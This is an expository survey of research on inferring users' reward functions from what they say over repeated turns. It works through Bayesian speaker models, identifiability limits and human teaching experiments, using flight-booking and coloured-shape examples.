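# Learning reward functions from what users say about their preferences over repeated turns

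## Reward functions, preferences and what a user's words can reveal

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what a person wants from evidence the person supplies. Otherwise, a programmer has to specify the goal in advance, which is hard for most everyday tasks. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as a demonstration, a click, or a choice between two recordings of a robot. A smaller line of research uses ordinary language, particularly what a user says to an assistant over several turns. If this works, after a user has asked for a few flights, the assistant should be able to book the next one without asking.

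Suppose a user asks for flights and is offered a nonstop JetBlue flight at $300 and a one-stop Delta flight at $200. The user types "the JetBlue flight, please". A week later the assistant books a one-stop flight on its own initiative, and the user replies "not that one, I hate changing planes". These two messages give three kinds of information. "The JetBlue flight, please" selects one of the current options, "not that one" judges what the assistant just did, and "I hate changing planes" describes a preference that will presumably still hold next month.

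*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same division, calling the three types imperative, descriptive and evaluative feedback. Its program scores how positive a remark is, works out what the remark is about, and looks for preferences that would explain the score. "Good job" is about everything the learner just did. "You should have gone to the living room" is about an action it could have taken, and "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is about one property of the situation. Praise is therefore the vaguest of the three, since a user who is pleased with a nonstop JetBlue booking may like the airline or the fact that the flight is nonstop. Praise also depends on what the user expected. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it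 did relative to their expectations.

Real messages usually both pick out an option and hint at the user's preferences. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) collected the FlightPref dataset by having pairs of people play a flight-booking game. One player asked for "one stop that is short", which picks out a flight and also hints at a preference. The paper's leading example is a user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight happens to be expensive. From the flight alone, a learner would suspect that the user likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the user said "JetBlue" and not "expensive", so the airline is the likelier reason for the choice, and the user may well prefer cheap flights, all else being equal.

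### Rewards, features and weights

A reward function is a rule that gives each option or course of action a number, higher when the user prefers it. In most of this research the rule works on features, which are measurable properties of an option such as price or number of stops. The usual form is linear:

r = θ · φ

Here φ is the list of an option's feature values and θ is the list of reward weights, which determine how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Suppose the features are whether the airline is JetBlue (1 or 0), the price in hundreds of dollars, and the number of stops. The JetBlue flight is then φ = (1, 3, 0) and the Delta flight is φ = (0, 2, 1). For a user with θ = (1, −0.5, −1), the JetBlue flight has a reward of 1 − 1.5 − 0 = −0.5 and the Delta flight has a reward of 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Only the difference between the rewards affects the choice, so it does not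 matter that both are negative.

People can act on such weights without being able to state them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng, both competent drivers, did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well. With a linear reward, no θ over these three features can represent the preference of someone who minds a stop only on short trips, so the learner would need another feature.

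Booking a flight is a one-step choice. The user faces a set of options, called the context, and somebody picks one. A robot crossing a room takes many actions, each of which changes what it can do next. The formal model of this is a Markov decision process, and the sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory. The reward of a trajectory, called its return, is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with later ones discounted. Lin and colleagues treat the one-step choice as a trajectory with a single action, so the same mathematics covers both.

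### Working backwards from evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. In an early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified the main problem, which is that any given behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, since it makes all behaviour equally good.

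People are also inconsistent, so a learner needs some account of how often they pick the worse option. The standard one for two options is the Bradley–Terry model, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the prevalent approach to learning from pairwise comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

With the rewards above, r(B) − r(A) is −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5, and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22. The model therefore gives a probability of 1/1.22, or 82%, that this user takes the JetBlue flight. If the two rewards were equal, the probability would be 50%.

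Jeon and colleagues generalise this to any number of options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β · r), where r is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. Bradley–Terry is the case with two options and β = 1. They also argue that nearly any feedback can count as a choice from some set. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, and a person who says something has chosen it over the other things they might have said.

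Bayes' rule turns such choices into beliefs. The learner holds a list of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. When evidence arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely that evidence would be if the candidate were the true one, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the posterior, the probabilities assigned to the possible reward functions after the evidence so far. For repeated turns, Lin and colleagues write it as

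P(θ | all messages so far) ∝ P(θ | latest message and its context) × P(θ | earlier messages)

which, when all candidates start out equally likely, comes to the same multiplication, one turn at a time.

In an invented example of what words can add, three candidate users start out equally likely, and each cares about only one feature. The user picks a flight by saying "the JetBlue flight," though "the nonstop" would have identified it equally well.

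| Candidate | θ | Chance of picking this flight | Probability after the choice | Chance of this wording | Probability after the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue | (1.5, 0, 0) | 82% | 45% | 60% | 67% |
| Dislikes stops | (0, 0, −1.5) | 82% | 45% | 20% | 22% |
| Dislikes high prices | (0, −1.5, 0) | 18% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

The choice makes the price-minder much less likely but leaves the JetBlue fan and the stop-hater equally likely, and repeating the same choice a hundred times would not separate them. The user's wording does separate them, through pragmatic inference, which means inferring what a user wants by reasoning about why they chose these words over others. This requires the figures in the fifth column, which are made up here. In a working system, they come from a speaker model, which estimates how likely a user with given reward weights is to say a given thing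 in a given context.

The multiplication also assumes that the remarks are independent given the weights. If a user keeps naming the airline out of habit, the remarks are not independent, and the learner will count one habit as several pieces of evidence.

### Why the reward and not just the right action

Booking the JetBlue flight was the right choice whether the user likes JetBlue or hates stops. Suppose the next search returns a JetBlue flight with one stop and a nonstop Delta flight at the same price. The right choice now depends on which of the two preferences the user has, and the assistant can't infer that from its earlier success.

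*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three outcomes. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that the user prefers A to C and C to B. While A is available, the learner chooses it, as the user would want. If A is removed, the learner chooses C, the outcome the user likes least. Observing the learner only while A was available would not reveal this error.

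The reason to infer a reward function is that it can carry over to new situations. Abbeel and Ng describe it as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they present this as the founding presupposition of their field, not as a finding. Their own algorithm provably performs about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's true reward function, but it may never recover that function. The guarantee applies to the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations, so it does not cover an assistant that sees new flights every week.

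*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit choices or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. By the paper's test, this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The reward functions for a user who prefers JetBlue and one who dislikes stops fail this test once the list of flights changes, because they can then favor different flights.

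### A click, a comparison and a sentence

A comparison of two options is a yes-or-no answer, so it carries at most one bit of information, and a click on one of three flights carries at most about 1.6. For linear rewards, as Jeon and colleagues note, a comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. The cut usually runs across several features at once. Choosing the $300 JetBlue flight over the Delta flight implies, for a user who never errs, only that

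θ(JetBlue) + θ(price) − θ(stops) ≥ 0

and this settles the sign of no single weight. Kaufmann and colleagues count it as a weakness of comparisons that they convey little per label, which makes it easy for a learner to credit the wrong feature. In their favour, people find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and more consistent.

"I hate changing planes" also rules out some reward functions, but it constrains only a single feature, with θ(stops) < 0. It would have been just as informative if both flights on the screen had been nonstop. A user can also mention something that no current option has.

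Sentences about preferences mostly leave out how strong those preferences are. Lin and colleagues found that even players who tried to describe their whole reward function left the trade-offs between features ambiguous. Clicks are good evidence of these trade-offs. Someone who pays $100 more to avoid a stop on the same airline has shown that avoiding it is worth at least $100 to them, which few people would volunteer in words. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, so a learner that translates every sentence into a click before learning from it loses the information that sentences convey best.

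Sentences are also riskier to interpret than clicks. The alternatives a user rejects with a click are on the screen, but with a sentence the learner has to guess what else the user might have said. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about these alternatives can make the inference worse. They also show why ignoring the alternatives doesn't solve the problem. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so.

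### Measuring whether the inferred reward is right

Held-out accuracy is how often the inferred reward function ranks the user's best option first in contexts that were not used to infer it. Lin and colleagues compute it on 1,000 random sets of three flights, where guessing scores 33%. A high score is harder to reach than it looks. Each flight has eight features, and a learner with one weight exactly right and no information about the others scores 43%. With four weights exactly right, it scores 65%.

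They also report the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the true weights are again (1, −0.5, −1). An estimate of (2, −1, −2) doubles every weight, so the options keep their ranking and held-out accuracy is 100%. An estimate of (0, 0, 0) gives every option the same score, so its predictions are no better than guessing. Both estimates are a distance of 1.5 from the true weights.

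For an assistant that only has to choose an option, held-out accuracy is the better guide. But it depends on which options the experimenter generates, and it counts a mistake between two nearly equal flights the same as a disastrous booking. Regret, the reward lost by acting on the estimate instead of the truth, does weigh mistakes by their size. The scale of the weights can also matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the weights raises the probability of the JetBlue choice from 82% to 95%, which matters to an assistant deciding whether it is sure enough to book without asking.

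Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions that ignores scale. It removes differences that can never affect which behaviour is best, then correlates the two functions over a range of situations. They proved that a small distance limits regret, but the limit grows with the overall size of the reward function. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no measure built this way is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst behaviour.

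### Where the preference comes from

Lin and colleagues compute weight distance and held-out accuracy using the true reward weights, which nobody can observe directly in a real person. How much a study can establish therefore depends on where the preference came from, who produced the words, and what the researchers checked the inferred reward against.

An assigned preference is a reward function that the experimenter gives a participant to act on. Lin and colleagues told their players that the flight preferences were fake and asked them to pretend. This method produces human language for which the true reward weights are known exactly. But the weights were drawn at random, so a player might have to request "the flight with the most stops". Players also didn't have to work out what they wanted, and none changed their mind partway through the game. Lin and colleagues leave people's real preferences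 to future work.

A simulated user is a program that holds a reward function and produces feedback from it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated six types of feedback, from ratings to descriptions, using a known reward and adjustable noise. Such data is easy to generate and repeatable, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of collecting feedback from people may explain why so many studies rely on it. However, the test is circular if the simulated user chooses by the same formula that the learner assumes. A good score then confirms that the inference works, but is no evidence that people choose that way.

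A participant's own preference is what they actually want. A deployed assistant would have to learn it, but the experimenter cannot observe it directly. Gleave and colleagues concede that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest looking for agreement between reward models trained by different methods, which is weak evidence when the methods share an assumption. Otherwise, researchers have to test the learner's estimate against what the person later chooses or says, and the test is only as reliable as those later responses.

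## Formal models of how a sentence carries information about reward

Two formal models estimate how probable a user's message is under each candidate reward function. One treats the message as a noisy measurement of the reward weights, and the other treats it as a choice among the things the user could have said.

### A remark as a measurement of the weights

In the model of Sumers and colleagues, the sentiment of a remark is a number ζ, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. What the remark is about becomes a list f, with one entry per feature recording how much the remark concerns it. The model then assumes that

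ζ ~ N(f · θ, σ²)

The sentiment follows a normal distribution with mean f · θ, the reward of whatever the remark is about, and variance σ². On average, users should sound pleased about things they find rewarding.

The type of remark determines f. Suppose the features are JetBlue, nonstop and morning departure, and the assistant has just booked a nonstop JetBlue flight in the evening instead of a nonstop Delta flight in the morning.

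| Remark | What it is about | Features | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | Everything the learner just did | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) |
| "You should have taken the Delta flight" | The action the user names | (0, 1, 1) | (0, ½, ½) |
| "I love nonstop flights" | The feature the user names | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The last column divides each list by its total, so that all three types carry equal weight.

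The learner's belief about θ is also normal, with a mean μ (its best estimate of each weight) and a covariance Σ (its uncertainty, including how errors in different weights go together). The standard update for this kind of model is

k = Σf / (f · Σf + σ²)

new μ = μ + k(ζ − f · μ)

new Σ = Σ − k(Σf)ᵀ

The term ζ − f · μ is the difference between the observed and predicted sentiment. The list k distributes this difference across the weights, and in the first update the less certain weights receive more of it.

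Sumers and colleagues start every weight at 0 with a variance of 25, and set σ² to ½. Each entry of k for JetBlue and nonstop is then 12.5/13, or 0.96. If "good job" scores 10 on the sentiment scale, which runs from −30 to 30, both estimates rise from 0 to 9.6. The average of the two weights is now fairly certain to be about 10, but each weight on its own is still uncertain. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.93, so if one estimate is too high, the other is almost certainly too low.

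Now the user adds "I love nonstop flights", which scores 16. The estimate for nonstop rises to 15.8, and the estimate for JetBlue falls from 9.6 to 3.9, although the remark didn't mention the airline. The model therefore suits repeated turns, because a specific remark can clarify what an earlier vague one was about.

The equation's weak point is that it equates strength of feeling with amount of reward, so a user in a good mood on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday will appear to have changed their preferences. The treatment of "you should have" is also crude. "The Delta flight would have been better" compares two flights and can be true when both are bad, but f contains only the features of the Delta flight, so the learner treats those features as good. Sumers and colleagues mention an alternative theory in which the teacher reacts to the preferences the learner seems to have rather than to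 what it did, but they don't implement it.

The regression also doesn't use the fact that the user chose to mention some features and not others. A second version of the program adds this with two rules of thumb. If a remark such as "pink circles" has no detectable sentiment, the program assumes a positive sentiment of 15. After each update, it also makes another, with a sentiment of −30, for every feature the remark left out, on the theory that people mention what matters. These rules helped with live teachers. But the second rule lowers the weights of unmentioned features instead of moving them towards zero, so a learner would gradually rate JetBlue lower for a user who talks only about stops.

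Recent work keeps the measurement idea and gives the job of measuring to a language model. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine spoken remarks with physical corrections to a robot or car. Prompted language models read the remark and its context, mark which features it concerns, and propose a shift in each weight along with a confidence. The learner treats the proposed shift as a noisy reading of the gap between the user's weights and its own estimate. If there is no physical evidence about a weight, its estimate moves by

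proposed shift × prior variance / (prior variance + language variance)

With equal variances, the learner accepts half of the proposal. High confidence makes the language variance small, so the learner accepts nearly all of the proposal. Weights that the remark doesn't concern have a tiny prior variance and barely move. Abi Nader and colleagues use this approach because they consider it "not feasible" to model how people generate free-form sentences. They must instead assume that the language model's proposals are right on average and that its confidence is meaningful.

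### A sentence as something the user chose to say

Lin and colleagues model how people generate sentences, using an approach from the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of pragmatic inference from cognitive science. In the framework's standard example, a person who says "I ate some of the cookies" presumably didn't eat all of them, because they could have said "all", which is more precise.

Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the user's reward function. Their speaker model gives the probability of an utterance u from a user with weights θ in a context M:

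P(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The term p_action covers messages whose purpose is to get the right flight booked now. It adds up, over all the flights ξ on the screen,

p_refer(u | ξ, M) × p_opt(ξ | θ, M)

Here p_opt is the probability that a user with weights θ wants flight ξ. It has the exp(β · r) form common in reward learning, but Lin and colleagues set β to infinity, so the user always wants the best flight. The other factor, p_refer, is the probability that the user asks for that flight in these words. It is proportional to the probability that a simple listener would pick the flight after hearing them. Lin and colleagues use a neural network trained on the players' messages as this listener.

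The term p_reward is the probability of the words as a description of the user's preferences, whatever is on the screen. A second neural network, trained to match messages with reward weights, estimates it. Bayes' rule then turns the whole thing around:

P(θ | u, M) ∝ P(u | θ, M) × P(θ)

The number α measures how nearsighted the speaker is. When α = 1, words matter only through the flight they pick out. "The JetBlue flight" and "the nonstop" then have the same effect on the posterior if both identify the same flight, since p_refer is the same for every θ and cancels out. Earlier systems worked this way, translating language into an action and then applying inverse reinforcement learning to the action. When α = 0, the available flights don't affect the inference, so "the JetBlue flight" is equally strong evidence of liking JetBlue whether that flight was the cheapest or the most expensive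 on the list. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 for every message, and in their flight game this predicted players' best flights in new contexts better than α = 0 or α = 1 did.

### The JetBlue example over two rounds

Suppose the screen shows flights A (JetBlue, $400), B (Delta, $150) and C (Delta, $250). The user likes either JetBlue, expensive flights or cheap flights, with equal probability, and can say only "the JetBlue flight", "the expensive flight" or "the cheap flight". The user says "the JetBlue flight".

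The action term, p_action, is 0.5 for the user who likes JetBlue and the user who likes expensive flights, and 0 for the user who likes cheap flights. The first two both want A, and two of the three messages identify A, so each of those messages has a p_refer of 0.5. The third user wants B, and "the JetBlue flight" would never get B booked.

For the description term, assume that users name what they like 80% of the time and use each of the other two messages 10% of the time. The values of p_reward are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With α = 0.5:

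| User likes | p_action | p_reward | Average of the two | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Expensive flights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheap flights | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The averages happen to sum to one, so they need no rescaling.

In the second round the options are D (JetBlue, $120), E (Delta, $380) and F (Delta, $250), and the user again says "the JetBlue flight". JetBlue is now the cheapest. A user who likes cheap flights and a user who likes JetBlue would both want D, while a user who likes expensive flights would want E.

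| User likes | Before | p_action | p_reward | Average of the two | Before × average | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.4225 | 0.93 |
| Expensive flights | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0150 | 0.03 |
| Cheap flights | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.0150 | 0.03 |

The user said the same words in both rounds, but the prices had swapped. Each round was evidence against one of the price explanations, while both were consistent with the user liking JetBlue.

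The choice of α changes how quickly the learner gets there:

| α | Posterior after round one | Posterior after round two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (action only) | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 |
| 0 (description only) | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.015, 0.015 |

The learner with both kinds of evidence ends up the least certain because the mixture assumes the user was either pointing at a flight or describing themselves, and the learner doesn't know which. Multiplying the two terms, as if the user had sent two separate messages, would give 0.89, 0.11 and 0 after the first round.

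The action-only learner is right here, but it is too certain. After one message, it assigned zero probability to the user liking cheap flights, and no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the user did like cheap flights but had misread the prices on the first screen, the learner could never correct its mistake. Lin and colleagues' trained listener rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so their system is less extreme.

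### When users point and when they describe

Fixing α at 0.5 means treating every message as equally likely to be a pointer or a description. But some messages are clearly one or the other, and Lin and colleagues found that an ideal learner that could use the better pure model for each message would outperform their mixture. One of their hard cases is "I like the cheap jetblue flight", which could state a taste for JetBlue or merely identify a flight.

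*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who chooses words that will lead the listener to act well, and a listener who infers the speaker's reward function from those words. It builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), in which a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote only as evidence of what the designer wanted, and it applies the same idea to sentences.

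How well the listener acts depends on how many decisions it will make. In their model it makes H decisions, called the horizon. The speaker can see the options for the first one but not for the rest, and values an utterance at

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

where U_present is the reward the listener will get from the visible options and U_future is the average reward it will get from options nobody has seen yet. To see how this works, take an invented case in which "book the JetBlue flight" has a present value of 2 and a future value of 0.5, while "I like nonstop flights" has values of 1.5 and 1.2. If the assistant will book one flight, the instruction wins by 2 to 1.5. If it will book two, the description wins by 1.35 to 1.25, and with four by about 1.28 to 0.88. A user who expects to approve each booking should therefore give instructions, and one who wants to be left alone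 should describe their preferences.

The simulations use nine kinds of mushroom, which combine three colours with three textures, and each patch contains three mushrooms. An instruction names a kind to pick, and a literal-minded listener picks at random if that kind isn't in the patch. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". In one example, a speaker with a short horizon directs the listener to the spotted red mushroom in the patch, while a speaker with a longer horizon warns about blue ones. The speaker with the longest horizon says that green is valuable, which doesn't help in this patch but is the most useful fact for others. At horizons longer than two, the simulated speakers used only descriptions.

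Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, add that instructions become relatively more useful when there are more options, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best one. This should matter for flight searches, which may return thirty results.

An experiment then tested the model on people. Participants learned what each mushroom feature was worth, then guided 28 tourists each. Each tourist would visit the patch on the screen and then zero, one or three unknown patches. For each tourist, participants chose an instruction or a description from drop-down menus. After exclusions, 99 people produced 2,772 utterances. As predicted, participants preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only the patch on the screen, and descriptions when the tourist would also visit unknown patches.

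The researchers gave each utterance to several listeners and measured the average reward each would earn on all possible patches. A listener that picked at random would earn 0, and one that knew the weights perfectly would earn 1.75.

| Listener | Future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 |
| Reasons about the speaker, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Reasons about the speaker, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
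| Reasons about the speaker, knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Reasons about the speaker, infers H from the words | 0.94 |

To infer H, the listener estimates the horizon and the reward function jointly. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking only about the current patch, so the listener generalises cautiously, while a description suggests that the speaker is thinking ahead. This listener did slightly better than the one given the true horizon, presumably because participants didn't follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters controlled the horizon.

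Nearly all of the benefit came from instructions, for which reasoning about the speaker raised future reward by 0.42 on average. For descriptions, it lowered future reward by 0.07. The speaker model maximises the listener's reward regardless of truth, so it predicts exaggeration, such as saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. Participants almost always told the truth, but the listener model assumed exaggeration and so gave too much weight to values other than the stated one. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues) later proposed a speaker model whose utility depends on both true beliefs and good actions.

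An assistant should therefore read more into "the JetBlue flight" than it literally says, but take "I hate changing planes" at face value. Following instructions literally has a drawback, since 57% of them named a mushroom that was the best one there but not the best kind overall. The experiment is good evidence about when people choose each form, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, because each tourist got a single message and participants could say only what the menus allowed. For free text, Lin and colleagues use the short messages in their training data to approximate what else the speaker could have said.

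### Where the assumptions break

All of these models can misinterpret a sentence if their assumptions about the speaker are wrong. In the mushroom simulations, a listener that assumed a long horizon did worse than a literal listener when the speaker was thinking only about the current patch, because it interpreted "pick this one" as a considered statement about mushrooms in general. Treating the horizon as unknown avoided this error but made the inferences more cautious.

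Treating messages as independent given the reward is riskier over many turns. Suppose the flights from the first screen come up ten times, and the user says "the JetBlue flight" every time. Each message favours the user who likes JetBlue over the one who likes expensive flights by 0.65 to 0.30, so after ten the odds are about 2,300 to 1. All of this certainty comes from the wording. If we allow a 10% chance that the user always names the airline when that identifies the flight, the same ten messages leave the odds at about 53 to 47, because the habit would explain them equally well for either user.

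Lin and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their data. Players kept mentioning the same prominent features from round to round, while the flights they asked for continued to provide new information about all the features. The researchers' trained models nonetheless treat each message as independent given the reward. The natural fix is to infer the user's way of speaking along with their preferences, as the mushroom listener does with H, and to carry both forward. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) similarly argues that resolving ambiguity over a long instruction-following interaction requires a model of the partner that adapts over time. It also addresses whether a system can cancel an inference that turns out to be wrong. Multiplying the evidence from each message together makes this hard. If a user says "I only said JetBlue because it was quicker to type", the learner would have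 to reinterpret the earlier messages, but it has already combined them into one set of probabilities.

The models also assume that preferences stay fixed. Suppose the user sends twenty messages like those in the example, ten on each screen, and then switches to wanting the cheapest flight. On the first screen, "the cheap flight" favours the user who likes cheap flights by 0.9 to 0.05, but the user would have to say it twelve times before the learner rated a liking for cheap flights as more likely than a liking for JetBlue. QuickLAP instead resets the prior variance at each turn, so the twentieth remark can move the estimate as far as the first, but the learner never becomes more certain, however consistent the user is. Abi Nader and colleagues assume stable preferences only within an episode of interaction.

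Finally, someone has to choose the features. If a user likes JetBlue for the legroom and legroom isn't on the list, the learner will attribute the preference to the airline, and its predictions may be wrong once JetBlue changes its seats. A user's silence about a feature is also hard to interpret. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that people demonstrating a task don't always attend to every feature that matters. The values of the features they ignore then vary from one demonstration to the next, and standard methods interpret this variation as indifference. The same mistake is easy to make with language. A user who never mentions stops may be indifferent to them or may have seen only nonstop flights, and the rule that marks down unmentioned features treats both cases the same way.

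### What words and choices leave open

Even if every assumption holds, some reward functions may be impossible to tell apart. In the speaker model, two users are indistinguishable if they would send every message with the same probability on every screen they will see. Skalse and colleagues extend this to any source of data by grouping all reward functions that would produce the same data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same grouping to define the ambiguity of a data source.

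With α = 1 and β infinite, the groups are large because any two sets of weights that give the same best flight on every screen belong together. Each group includes every rescaling of θ, so the learner can't tell a mild preference from a strong one if both lead to the same choices. On the first screen alone, the user who likes JetBlue and the one who likes expensive flights are also in the same group. The second screen separates them because they want different flights there.

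New contexts are therefore more informative than repetition. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. They recommend using data from several environments, because most sources of behaviour are ambiguous in similar ways within a single one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) lists earlier papers that narrowed down the possible rewards by using demonstrations from multiple environments or multiple experts.

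Language can help because it is ambiguous in different ways from demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses an instruction to work out which parts of the situation are relevant, and the learner must then ignore the rest when it infers a reward from a demonstration. The demonstration in turn clarifies vague instructions. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) collects preferences about individual features as well as whole options, on the hypothesis that breaking a preference into parts makes the reward easier to learn.

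The strength of a preference is harder to recover from either source. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones, since a person who often picks the worse of two options must find them close. But this works only if the assumed formula for mistakes is right and the same comparison is repeated many times. The formula also gives the same predictions for a careful person with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences, because β and θ appear only as a product. Lin and colleagues noticed that players tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, so a mention is evidence of a large weight, though this inference also depends on the speaker model.

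Some ambiguities are harmless for flights but not for longer tasks. Adding 5 to the reward of every flight doesn't change which flight is best, because the user books one flight either way. In a task that can end early, adding 5 to every step gives a robot extra reward for taking longer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that under the standard model, which scores each recording by its total reward, comparisons can't reveal such a constant, even though the constant can change the best behaviour.

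All of these learners can generalise from A, B and C to a flight they have never seen because they assume that the reward is linear in shared features. If the reward could be any function, the first screen would give no information about the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for sequential tasks. If the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, and actions have different effects in training and in use, then demonstrations and many other kinds of data may leave the rewards of the affected actions completely unconstrained.

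Some of the ambiguity in the JetBlue example does no harm in the next booking. After the first round, the learner assigns only a 65% probability to the user liking JetBlue. But a user who likes cheap flights would also want the JetBlue flight on the second screen, so booking it without asking would have a 70% chance of being right. The remaining 30% is the probability that the user likes expensive flights, and only a question about price versus airline could reduce that risk.

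## Experiments in which one person teaches another an assigned preference

The founding experiments on learning rewards from free-form messages appeared in 2021 and 2022. In both, the researchers assigned one player a random reward function and let that player type messages to a partner who had to act on that function. They then replaced the partner with programs. Sumers and colleagues used a game about collecting coloured shapes, and Lin and colleagues used the flight-booking game that produced FlightPref.

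### Collecting coloured shapes

Sumers and colleagues recruited 104 pairs of teachers and learners on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The learner steered a robot around a screen with 20 shapes, five in each corner, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Both saw the shapes, but only the teacher saw their point values. A shape's colour determined the sign of its value and its form determined the magnitude, so one teacher's pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and the pink triangles 1 to 3. Permuting three colours and three forms gave 36 possible codes, and each teacher's assigned preference was one of these.

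In each episode the learner had eight seconds to collect shapes, enough time to reach one corner. The teacher then had as long as they liked to type feedback. Each pair played ten episodes, each with a new layout, and both players earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.00 that depended on the learner's score.

The teachers received no instructions about what kind of feedback to give. Sumers and colleagues sorted the feedback with a classifier trained on 685 remarks from pilot games, so the shares are estimates. Evaluative feedback ("Keep it up excellent") appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback ("The light-blue squares are high valued") in 34%, and imperative feedback ("Top left would have been better") in 6%. The shares total more than 100% because some episodes contained more than one kind.

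Teachers described a lot at first and gave more praise as their learners improved. When learners scored badly in the sixth episode, teachers went back to describing more and praising less. This suggests that teachers were reacting to how well the learner did and had not simply run out of things to explain. A reward learner would therefore get the most specific messages early or after a mistake. A program that starts collecting messages once its user is satisfied will mostly receive general praise such as "good job".

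The researchers also measured how much their programs learned from each kind of feedback by updating them on one kind at a time and having them play 100 new layouts. The program that did best with descriptions reached 58.2% of the maximum score from descriptions alone, 50.4% from praise and criticism, and 31.7% from imperatives.

The rarity of imperatives probably has more to do with this game than with how people teach. A learner could pick up 124 different combinations of shapes on each layout, and typing out the best one is harder than typing "pink squares are good". When the options are three flights on a screen, naming the best one is easier than describing the preference. The rise and fall in the use of descriptions is more likely to carry over to other settings, since it results from a teacher wanting to fix errors.

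### Replayed and live teachers

Sumers and colleagues tested three programs. The literal program regresses sentiment on features, and the pragmatic program adds the two rules of thumb about neutral remarks and unmentioned features. The third is a small neural network that predicts the weights directly from a message and the shapes collected. The researchers trained it on 388 of the recorded episodes and always tested it on teachers and codes it had not seen. They first tested the programs by replaying the recorded games. The program received each message along with what the human learner had just collected, updated its weights, and played the next layout. Then they recruited 148 new people from Prolific, another recruitment site, to teach the programs live.

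| Learner | Score with replayed feedback | Score with live feedback | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Human | | 44.3 | 104 |

The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over all ten episodes. They look low partly because they include the first episodes, when every learner was guessing.

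All three programs did better with live teachers. This is to be expected, since a live teacher can respond to a program's own mistakes. If a program wrongly concludes that blue shapes are valuable, a live teacher sees it collecting them and objects. The teacher in a recording was watching a human who may never have touched a blue shape, so the recording may not include that correction.

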